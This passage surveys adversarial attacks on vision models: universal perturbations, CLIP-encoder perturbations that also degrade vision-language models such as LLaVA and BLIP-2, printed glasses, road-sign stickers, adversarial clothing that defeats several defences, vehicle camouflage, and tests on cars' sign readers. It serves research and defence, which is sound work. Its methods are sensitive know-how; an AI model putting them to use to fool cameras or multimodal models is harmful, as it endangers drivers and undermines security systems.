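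A two-dimensional example shows how curved boundaries help the attacker. An image is at the origin, and its nearest boundary is 1 unit to the north. If the boundary is a straight line running east to west, moving east never crosses it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 5 that encloses the image and passes through the same northern point, moving east crosses it after 3 units. With a radius of 2.5, the distance is 2 units. Another image's nearest boundary may lie to the south, but if it curves around the image in the same way, the same move east will cross it.

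In their proof, κ measures the curvature and is the reciprocal of the radius in the example. If the boundaries around most images curve inwards along most directions in a shared set of m dimensions, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

in units of the distance to the nearest boundary. Greater curvature makes both terms smaller.

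They tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. They used 100 images to find the directions of greatest shared curvature and then drew random perturbations from those directions. These fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, about as many as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. The most curved directions also partly overlapped in two different networks, which may explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

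*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that the link between curvature and vulnerability is a correlation observed in neural networks, not a rule for all classifiers. How easily an attacker can get an image misclassified depends on the image's distance from the decision boundary, and a curved boundary is not always closer than a flat one.

The crops suggest a complementary account. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the perturbation tends to contribute more to the class scores than the photograph does, so the network responds to δ almost as if it were an image. That would explain the dominant labels. This account adds to the geometric one, which describes where the vulnerable directions are, by describing what the network detects in them.

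### What universality costs the attacker

A ten-step per-image attack computes ten gradients for every image. Shafahi and colleagues' universal attack made ten passes over 5,000 images, computing 50,000 gradients in total, so it takes less computation once the attacker wants to alter more than 5,000 images. It also needs no new gradients when another image arrives, which matters for uses such as live video.

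Generators have reduced this speed advantage. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a generator that takes an image and produces a perturbation for it in about 0.28 milliseconds on Inception v3. The remaining advantage of a universal perturbation is that the attacker can prepare it without seeing the input.

Universal perturbations usually need a larger budget or succeed less often than per-image ones. Shafahi and colleagues note that universal attacks on ImageNet typically use a budget of 10/255, while 2/255 is often enough for a per-image attack to do considerable damage. At equal budgets, Poursaeed and colleagues' targeted attack on Inception v3 succeeded on 89.1% of images with a separate perturbation for each image and on 52.0% with a universal one.

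They found a smaller gap on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker tried to make the network output one fixed, false label map, and they measured success as the share of pixels that matched it.

| Budget | One perturbation for all scenes | A separate perturbation for each scene |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 10/255 | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| 20/255 | 97.2% | 98.2% |

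Universal attacks are also easier to defend against. In Shafahi and colleagues' *universal adversarial training*, the defender keeps a single δ throughout training and updates it once per batch, together with the weights. This takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under a universal attack rose from 9.2% to 91.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.5%. But the same network had only 17.2% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack on each image, so resistance to universal perturbations is poor evidence of resistance to attacks in general.

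### Universal over what?

Papers use "universal" for several kinds of generality. In the original sense, a universal perturbation is a single perturbation applied to many inputs. The attacks in the 2026 transfer benchmark are transferable but not universal in this sense, because Wang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of their 1,000 images.

Vehicle camouflage is harder to classify, because a researcher might call a paint pattern universal when it hides several vehicles from several object detectors, which are models that locate and label objects in a scene. Hiding different vehicles is universality in the original sense, but working against different detectors is transfer. A pattern designed for one car that hides that car from ten detectors is only transferable.

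Photographs of the same car from many angles count as different inputs, so if μ contains only such photographs, almost any physical attack that survives a change of viewpoint satisfies the formal definition. The number of different objects the pattern works on is more informative.

In *Beyond Boundaries*, Wang and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of generality. A *cross-domain* attack is computed on one dataset but works on models trained on another, and a *cross-task* attack works on a model that does a different job, such as detecting objects instead of classifying images.

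### Universal perturbations against CLIP encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) aimed for all of these properties at once. They attacked CLIP-type encoders, which also served as surrogates in the attacks on chatbots. Such an encoder can classify a photograph without further training by finding the class description whose list of numbers best matches the photograph's.

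The attack looks for one δ, with a budget of 12/255, that changes the encoder's output as much as possible when added to an image, on average over many images and surrogate encoders. It has a pool of up to 64 surrogates. Computing gradients on all of them at every step would take too long, so the attack picks a few each time. It favours encoders that δ has not yet fooled and adds a bonus for those it has rarely chosen.

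They tested the result on eight image datasets and nine encoders outside the surrogate set. Their "attack success rate" is the relative drop in a model's score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

| Attack | Average relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best earlier universal attack | 51.6% |
| Same objective, one surrogate | 48.4% |
| 16 surrogates | 69.2% |
| 32 surrogates | 73.6% |
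| 64 surrogates | 75.6% |

Huang and colleagues credit much of this to the rule for choosing surrogates. But with 16 surrogates, choosing at random still gave 66.9%, so most of the gain over a single surrogate came from having a varied set. The rule more clearly saves computing time. Using one well-chosen encoder per step took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.0 GPU-days.

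The same perturbation also affected four vision-language models that write captions and answer questions, though much less evenly. With 64 surrogates, the caption score on one dataset fell by 64.1% for BLIP-2 but by 29.6% for LLaVA-7B. On one question-answering test, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.0%.

Many of the perturbations look to people like buildings mixed with fragments of text, but the encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. Huang and colleagues published a collection of untargeted and targeted perturbations. Someone who downloads one can use it without a surrogate model, gradients or queries, as long as they can alter the image file before the model receives it.

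## Physically realisable attacks: from pixels to printed objects

A person walking past a security camera can change what it photographs but cannot alter the image file. An attack is physically realisable if the attacker can produce it in the physical world, for example by printing, wearing or projecting it, and it still works after a sensor has captured it. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) similarly describes an attacker who can change the physical things that appear in an image but not the image itself.

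Guo and colleagues list lighting, viewing angle, the limits of printing and the surroundings as conditions that a physical attack must withstand. A printer cannot reproduce every colour in the attack's pattern, and it shifts many of those it can. From far away, several printed dots fall on one camera pixel, which records their average, so a fine chequerboard of black and white turns into plain grey. A sideways view squeezes the pattern and may hide part of it. Light changes its brightness and tint, and the camera adds noise, blur and compression.

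### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether ordinary digital attacks work through a camera. They computed adversarial examples on Inception v3 without doing anything to help the perturbations survive printing and photography. They printed the images on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone. Software then used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop each picture out of the photograph.

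They measured the *destruction rate*, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation. If 50 images fool the network as files and 20 of those no longer do so once printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 40%. These are their results for about 100 randomly chosen images per attack, with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate |
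|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative attack towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the digital files worked worst once the images were printed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. This is similar to how iterative attacks overfit a surrogate model, except that here the image changes and the model stays the same. The effect was even larger when they used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence, with the destruction rate for the least-likely-class attack rising to 87.5%.

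Printing also causes errors by itself. The network correctly classified an eighth of the successful FGSM images once they were printed, but its accuracy on the FGSM images stayed the same because it misclassified others that it had got right as files. Its accuracy on the matching clean images fell from 85.3% to 79.8%. A physical test therefore needs photographs of unaltered objects for comparison.

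Smaller perturbations survived less often, with a destruction rate of 61.1% for FGSM at a budget of 2/255. In separate tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

All the photographs were taken in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that these printouts seem to work only in such limited settings. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that Lu and colleagues claimed in 2017 that adversarial examples were no concern for object detection in self-driving cars, because physical conditions keep changing as a car moves. Later attacks accounted for these changing conditions when computing the adversarial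 example.

### Eyeglass frames and printable colours

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks whose weights they had. In image files, changing the pixels of the whole face by an average of 1.7 levels out of 255 fooled the networks every time. But printing and scanning such a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times the size of the perturbation. They therefore changed only a pair of eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there change by any amount.

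To impersonate a person c, the attacker looks for frame colours r that solve

$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{x\in X}L\big(f(x+r),c\big)+a\cdot TV(r)+b\cdot NPS(r)$$

X is a set of photographs of the attacker's own face, so the same eyeglass frames have to work across small changes of pose and expression. Each step also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, since glasses slip. An attacker who only wants to avoid recognition raises the loss for their own identity instead.

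*Total variation*, TV, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

In a row of four pixels, the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Both patterns contain the same colours, but a camera is much more likely to blur the first into grey. A low total variation also gives the smooth patches of colour that people expect in real objects.

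The *non-printability score*, NPS, measures how far a colour is from anything the printer can produce. For one pixel p̂ and a set P of printable colours, it is

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

If a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel's score is the product of its distances from those greys. A pixel of 0.5 scores zero because it matches one of them. A pixel of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Sharif and colleagues found their printer's palette by printing a colour chart, photographing it and reducing the photographed colours to 30. They also measured how the printer shifted each colour and corrected for it before printing.

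Three of the researchers then wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents to print. They attacked one network that recognised 10 people and another that recognised 143. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded.

| Wearer | Avoiding recognition, 10 people | Impersonation, 10 people | Avoiding recognition, 143 people | Impersonation, 143 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 87.87% | 100% | 100% |
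| B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 100% | 16.22% |
| C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 100% | 100% |

Impersonation success depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target, which Sharif and colleagues drew at random. When the system required a minimum confidence to accept a match, wearer A's success rate fell from 87.87% to 48.48%, and the two rates near 16% fell to zero. Wearer C could not avoid recognition by the smaller network with the standard frames and needed a larger pair covering 10% of the image. C was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network may have linked glasses with C.

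The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. Sharif and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic for access control inside a building, but the results provide little evidence about how the attack would work against a street camera.

### Expectation over transformation

Sharif and colleagues averaged over photographs of one face and small movements of the frames. With expectation over transformation, Athalye and colleagues extended this average to a whole distribution T of conditions that the attacker chooses. Let x be the original surface pattern of an object, x′ the altered pattern and y* the chosen wrong label. The objective is

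$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^{*}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Each transformation t turns the pattern into an image, for example by rendering a turtle with that pattern from one angle under one lamp. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the chosen label. The second term measures how different the altered object looks, and λ sets its weight. LAB is a colour space in which numerical distance roughly matches perceived difference. The formula compares the original and altered objects after the transformation because a change to the pattern matters only to the extent that it is visible in the image.

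The attacker cannot average over every possible view, so each step uses a random batch of 40. For one view, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of pixels from the pattern, plus a constant. If a picture pixel is 0.6 times pattern pixel A plus 0.4 times pattern pixel B, and its gradient is +0.5, it contributes +0.30 to the gradient for A and +0.20 to the gradient for B. The attacker adds up these contributions over all picture pixels, averages the totals over the batch and updates the pattern. Computing the geometry of a new view takes time, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

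"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first altered 1,000 flat photographs in simulation, and Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random rotations, shifts, rescalings and lighting changes. For ten simulated three-dimensional models, each with 20 target labels, the average was 83.4%. Results varied widely, so the attack failed from many angles on some objects.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested its attack on a turtle and a baseball, 3D-printed in colour and photographed 100 times each from many viewpoints. The transformations used to optimise the attack included printer colour errors, camera noise and varied lighting. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", the attack's target, in 82% of photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso", again the target, in 59%, gave another wrong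 label in 31% and was correct in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are too few to estimate how much less effective such attacks usually become when printed, but the results show that a change of viewpoint is not enough to protect a classifier.

The method averages only over the conditions in T, so if the attacker leaves out one that matters, such as creases in cloth, the finished object may fail when that condition occurs.

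### Stickers on road signs and patches in any scene

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier of US road signs that had 91% accuracy on its test images. They tried two attacks using a stop sign. In the first, they printed a full-size poster of the sign with subtle changes all over its surface. In the second, they limited the changes to stickers shaped like graffiti or abstract art, which they put on a real sign.

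"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested altered stop signs by photographing them from set positions, such as 5 feet away at angles of 0 and 15 degrees and 10 feet away at 0 and 30 degrees, and by filming a sign from a moving car. With black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong label, "Speed Limit 45", in every photograph from the set positions and in 84.8% of the video frames. It had classified the unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

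This is good evidence against the claim that motion defeats all such attacks. But the classifier only had to label a sign, whereas a car's software first has to find the sign in a wide scene, usually with an object detector. Eykholt and colleagues' result does not establish that a car would miss the sign or act on the error. (Researchers have since tested cars and cameras on sale.)

Brown and colleagues removed the need to alter a particular object. They optimised an adversarial patch for its average effect across different photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, which made it both physically realisable and universal. In their test with a banana, the classifier classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They note that someone could distribute a finished patch over the internet for others to print.

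### Patches and clothing against person detectors

Hiding an object from a detector is harder than changing a classifier's label. A detector proposes many boxes in an image, each with a label and a confidence score, and the attacker has to suppress every box that covers the object. Suppose three boxes cover one person, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the detector reports any box above 0.5. Lowering the first score to 0.4 does not hide the person, because the detector still reports the second box.

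*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which Thys and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker pastes a patch onto every person in a set of photographs and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the detector's highest score in each image. Once the score of one box falls below that of another, the attacker lowers the other. Thys and colleagues also penalised total variation and non-printability, and randomly varied the patch's position, rotation, brightness and noise.

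A flat patch has to face the camera to work, and most tests measured success only from the front. Researchers later printed a repeating pattern on cloth so that part of it shows from any side, and then computed patterns on a three-dimensional model of a clothed body. Some of these patterns imitate ordinary camouflage.

Zhang and colleagues used the three-dimensional method to test defences, having noticed that earlier tests used small patches. One defence, which limits unusually strong activations inside the network, worked well against patches of the standard size. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and optimised it to beat the defence, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one. An attacker is unlikely to carry a board that large, but a shirt and trousers cover at least as much of the body.

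They computed one pattern to attack three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector at once: one without a defence, one with adversarial training and one with the limit on activations. They printed the pattern on cloth, had a shirt and trousers made from it, and filmed two people turning in a circle. They counted an attack on a frame as successful if the detector found no box that matched the person with a score above 0.5. The table compares these clothes with a set whose pattern was computed only on the undefended detector.

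| Defence | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Clothes computed on three versions together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD, which masks regions with irregular pixels | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| LGS, which weakens abrupt colour changes | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi, which finds irregular regions and paints over them | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| SAC and NAPGuard, which use a trained network to find patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |
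| FNC, which limits strong activations | 95.31% | 98.44% |

Two further defences gave 81.25% and 94.53% with the second set, so it defeated all nine in most frames. Seven of the nine were not used to compute the pattern. SAC and NAPGuard gave the same figures as the undefended detector, which suggests that they detected nothing to remove, perhaps because they were trained on separate patches rather than whole outfits.

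Some defences worked until the attacker took them into account, as the low figures in the first column show. Adversarial training stopped about 95% of the attacks from clothes designed without accounting for it. When clothes were designed only against adversarial training, attack success rose to 76.56% against that defence but fell to 67.97% against the undefended detector.

The evidence is narrow. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 1/128, so each was probably measured on 128 frames. The frames show two young adults of similar height, and all the rates are for one detector. From the front, the clothes worked in more than 80% of frames against every defence. They worked less well from the side, where a camera captures less of the pattern, and most defences improved with distance.

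### Vehicle camouflage

Cars are a harder case than clothes because a camera may film them from any side and from much farther away. The attacker computes a paint pattern for the whole car on a three-dimensional model, using a renderer, a program that draws the model as a camera would photograph it. The renderer has to be differentiable, meaning that the attacker can calculate how each point of the paint affects the detector's score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used a renderer that simulates both direct light and reflections from the surroundings.

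They lowered the detectors' scores for the car while weakening the activations inside the detectors where the car appears. A total-variation term kept the pattern smooth. Without it, average success in simulation fell from 77–82% to 64–68%, depending on the group of detectors. They also blanked out random blocks of the pattern during the computation, so the attack did not depend on one small area that a passer-by or a tree might hide.

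Four detectors served as surrogates. The simulated test used 20 locations not used to compute the pattern, four lighting conditions, distances from 5 to 40 metres and views from all around the car. The physical test used photographs, taken from different angles and distances, of a 1:18 scale model car with the pattern printed on film and applied to it. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

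| Detectors attacked | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Other vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

The pattern worked at least as well on detectors outside the surrogate group. The study supports the claim that the pattern still works when printed and seen in real light, but its success rate on a full-size car could be quite different. A scale model does not weather, pick up dirt or move in traffic, and it avoids the need to paint several square metres of curved metal accurately.

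### What the step from file to object costs

The camouflage lost between 9 and 11 percentage points when it was tested physically instead of in the simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulated scenes and those of the physical test. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger loss in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*. They computed patches for five objects (a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant) and pasted them into photographs. They then printed the same patches on an industrial printer worth about $35,000 and stuck them on the objects. The camera stood half a metre away. They recorded each detector's confidence that the object was present.

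| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Patch pasted into the photograph | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Same patch, printed | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The pasted patch lowered average confidence by 0.31 and the printed one by 0.07, so less than a quarter of the effect remained after printing. For the potted plant, YOLOv3 was more confident with the printed patch (0.87) than with no patch (0.81). Even the pasted patch was not a very strong attack, since average confidence stayed at 0.66, above the 0.5 threshold that the clothing and camouflage studies use.

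Biton and colleagues blame the colour changes caused by printing and noise in the camera and surroundings. Between a digital patch and a photograph of its printed copy, 99.34% of pixels differed. When they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78.26% of pixels differed from one picture to the next. These counts are weak evidence alone because they include the smallest differences, but the largest change in any colour value was also much greater after printing, averaging 221 levels compared with 75 between successive photographs.

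They ran both attacks with a software library's default settings and, unlike Sharif and colleagues, did not measure their printer's colours beforehand. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about patches printed straight from a digital attack, but it doesn't imply that every printed patch loses three quarters of its strength. One study measured average confidence and the other the share of successes, so their losses are not directly comparable.

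Simulation can also mislead researchers about defences. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, Jedi was the best of nine defences against adversarial clothes optimised on three detectors, but four others did better when the clothes were filmed. Zhang and colleagues think Jedi benefited from flaws in the rendered images.

Many studies don't report how much effectiveness an attack loses when it is printed. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported detection scores for three detectors on thousands of digital images, but showed example pictures of the printed patch without a success rate. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) complain that physical tests are often unsystematic and present isolated successes. They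 write that when they physically tested their own patches on detectors other than the one used to compute them, the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other groups also leave out weak results, the published success rates of physical attacks are too high on average.

### Screens, projectors and lenses

Bagley and colleagues displayed their patches on a flat screen next to life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, so they could swap patches without moving anything. They tested distances from 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. A patch on a screen counts as physically realisable because a real object emits the light and a camera captures it. But nothing was printed, so they dropped the non-printability score. Their test provides good evidence about distance, angle and the camera, but no evidence about ink, folds in cloth or bending bodies. When real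 people carried the patches, the attack failed in most of the rotated and shifted positions.

Projected light also meets the definition. Biton and colleagues projected a patch onto an object, photographed the result, used the photograph to improve the patch, and repeated the process. The attacker does not need to simulate the printer, the light or the camera, because each step uses real equipment and lighting. In one example, Faster R-CNN detected a cup with a confidence of 1.0. A patch pasted into the photograph reduced this to 0.4 and a printed copy had no effect, but with the projected patch the detector missed the cup. The attacker needs a projector with a clear line of sight and a stationary object, preferably with a light-coloured surface. Biton and colleagues also used the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign.

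A sticker on the camera's lens is a less clear case of a physical attack. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) uses a mostly translucent sticker that alters every picture the camera takes, so it works like a universal perturbation. The sticker qualifies as physical because it is a real object whose effect has to survive the optics and the sensor. However, it stays fixed relative to the camera, so it does not have to withstand changes in its own distance or viewing angle. Someone also has to touch the camera, which an attack with printed glasses does not require. Opaque tape over the lens is not an adversarial example, because people could not make out the picture either.

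Attacks that exist only in simulation do not meet the definition, even if their designers call them physical. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) computed road paintings that look distorted from most positions but like a solid car from the height and distance of an approaching camera. In the driving simulator CARLA, the paintings fooled most of the detectors every time at about 7 metres. Nobody painted one on a road, so they are untested on real asphalt, under real lamps or through a real lens. It is also unclear whether they are adversarial examples, since a driver at the same spot might see a car too.

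## Physical attacks tested on commercial products and whole systems

Studies of printed patches, stickers and clothing usually test a model on separate photographs or video frames. A car's sign reader, however, films the same stop sign for several seconds, may store what it detected, and shows the driver a symbol only when needed. An attack can therefore fool the model in most frames while the product still works normally.

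### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large-scale test of physical attacks on traffic sign recognition in cars on the market. This feature reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and displays them to the driver. They found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States have it.

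A *hiding attack* stops the system from detecting a real sign, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect a sign that is not there. On the cars, Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, which disable the function most directly. They assumed a black-box attacker who relies on transfer.

Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues adapted to object detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. FTE's designers had also fooled one commercial car, whose model they did not name. None of the designers had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the designers' advice. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so poor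 reproduction is unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

The four cars were 2023 and 2024 models. Wang and colleagues list five models that include the four (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but under an agreement with the manufacturers they do not say which four they tested. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues computed each of the three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave them 30 combinations to test.

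They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun. They made three runs per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Without an attack, the cars displayed the right sign in every run.

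| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two attacks that worked, RP2 and SIB, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. That car reads both stop signs and speed limit signs, but neither attack hid the speed limit from it. RP2 worked only when Wang and colleagues computed it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they computed it on YOLOv5. Transfer rates between research models were a poor guide to which products an attack would fool. The attack with the best published rate failed in every test, while the one with the worst rate hid a sign completely from a popular car.

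The original papers mostly counted frames in which a research model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives in which a product failed to display it. The gap between the two averages, 51.6% and 6.67%, therefore reflects both a change of model and a stricter test.

Three runs per combination is also a small number, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues think more runs would change little, because no combination gave mixed results and the system has many chances to detect the sign in each run. They estimate that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change.

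The low speed may have made it harder to hide the sign than it would be on a road. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but under four at 30 mph, which leaves the system far less time to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because that figure counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested one model from each of four of those brands.

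### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues then investigated why attacks that worked on research models failed on cars. They parked each car, held up a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object in memory for at most about three seconds.

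They call this behaviour *spatial memorisation*. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that location, however long that takes. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the system could detect and store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose the system has 20 independent chances to store a sign as the car approaches. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign throughout with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The system accepts a fake sign that registers 10% of the time at each chance with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Averaged over frames, the hiding attack would score 90% and the fake sign 10%.

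Treating frames as independent is a strong assumption, because successive frames show the same sign in nearly the same light, and if one fools the model, the next probably will too. The results on the cars point the same way. An attack with a 12% chance of hiding the sign on each drive would succeed on all three drives only about once in 500 tries, yet two attacks did. They must have worked at nearly every moment of each approach, or the outcomes within a drive must have been closely linked.

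Memorisation cannot fully explain the failures either. The one car without it, which recognises only stop signs, resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that two attacks fooled does have it. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation as one major factor that "might" explain the attacks' low success rate. They ruled out stored maps as the cause, because they had just put up the test sign on the roof of a car park, where no map would show it. The cars' detectors may also differ from the surrogates.

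### Scoring an attack over the whole approach

The metrics that Wang and colleagues propose are more detailed than the example with 20 chances, because an attack usually works better at some distances than at others. They divide the approach into n stretches and measure f, the share of frames in which the attack works, separately in each one. The predicted success of a hiding attack over the whole approach is

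$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{n\,v\,t}}$$

and for a fake sign it is

$$\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{n\,v\,t}}$$

Here d is the distance at which the system would normally first detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The number of chances to store it is d/(vt), and the exponent divides these equally among the stretches. Both formulas still multiply the probabilities as if they were independent.

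The result depends heavily on t. With d = 30 metres and v = 10 metres per second, a system that needs one second to store a sign has three chances to do so, and an attack that works in 90% of frames at every distance succeeds 73% of the time. If the system needs only a tenth of a second, it has 30 chances and the attack succeeds 4% of the time. The parking test showed only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

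They printed the three attacks on stop signs, measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and compared the usual average over frames with their own score. They tested each attack on the model it was designed for and on six other research models.

| Attack | Designed-for model, average over frames | Designed-for model, whole approach | Six other models, average over frames | Six other models, whole approach |
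|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Much of the drop comes from the range of 15 to 20 metres, where FTE hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames, compared with 88.9% within 5 metres and 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres. A car with spatial memorisation would almost certainly store the sign in that range. Earlier papers often called an attack effective if it worked at most distances, which is not enough against such a system.

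Fake signs do much better on the new score. SIB includes both kinds of attack, and when the attacked model was its designers' own surrogate, its hiding attack was about three times as effective as its fake sign on average over frames. Over the whole approach, however, the hiding attack scores 45.1% and the fake sign 87.6%. On the six other models, the figures are 12.4% and 64.2%. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their formulas, a fake sign does at least as well as a hiding attack with the same success rate in each stretch. For example, with five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the fake sign 96.9%.

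The score can also make an elaborate attack look unnecessary. One technique nests a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. It raised the average share of frames in which an RP2 fake sign succeeded from under 70% to over 80%, but the predicted success over the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

These figures for fake signs are predictions from research models, since Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars. They also left out attacks that make the system read one sign as another, such as Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. The outcome of such attacks would depend on whether the system replaces its stored reading with a later one. If it does, a speed limit attack has to work close to the sign. If it doesn't, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign.

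A defence against attacks that hide a sign needs to reveal it only once during the approach, but a defence against fake signs has to reject them every time.

### From detection to driving

Making an object disappear from a self-driving car's dashboard display does not by itself change how the car drives. Detection feeds into tracking, then into planning, which chooses a path, and finally into control, which steers and brakes. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* that Ningfei Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that attacks which made the detector miss its object more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a full driving system. A detector that misses an object in 70% of frames still finds it in the other 30%, and a tracker can often fill in the gaps.

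Sato and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that adversarial patches on the road surface can make a car with automated lane centring leave its lane before the driver has time to react. Steering responds continuously to what the camera detects, so an attack may need to work only briefly.

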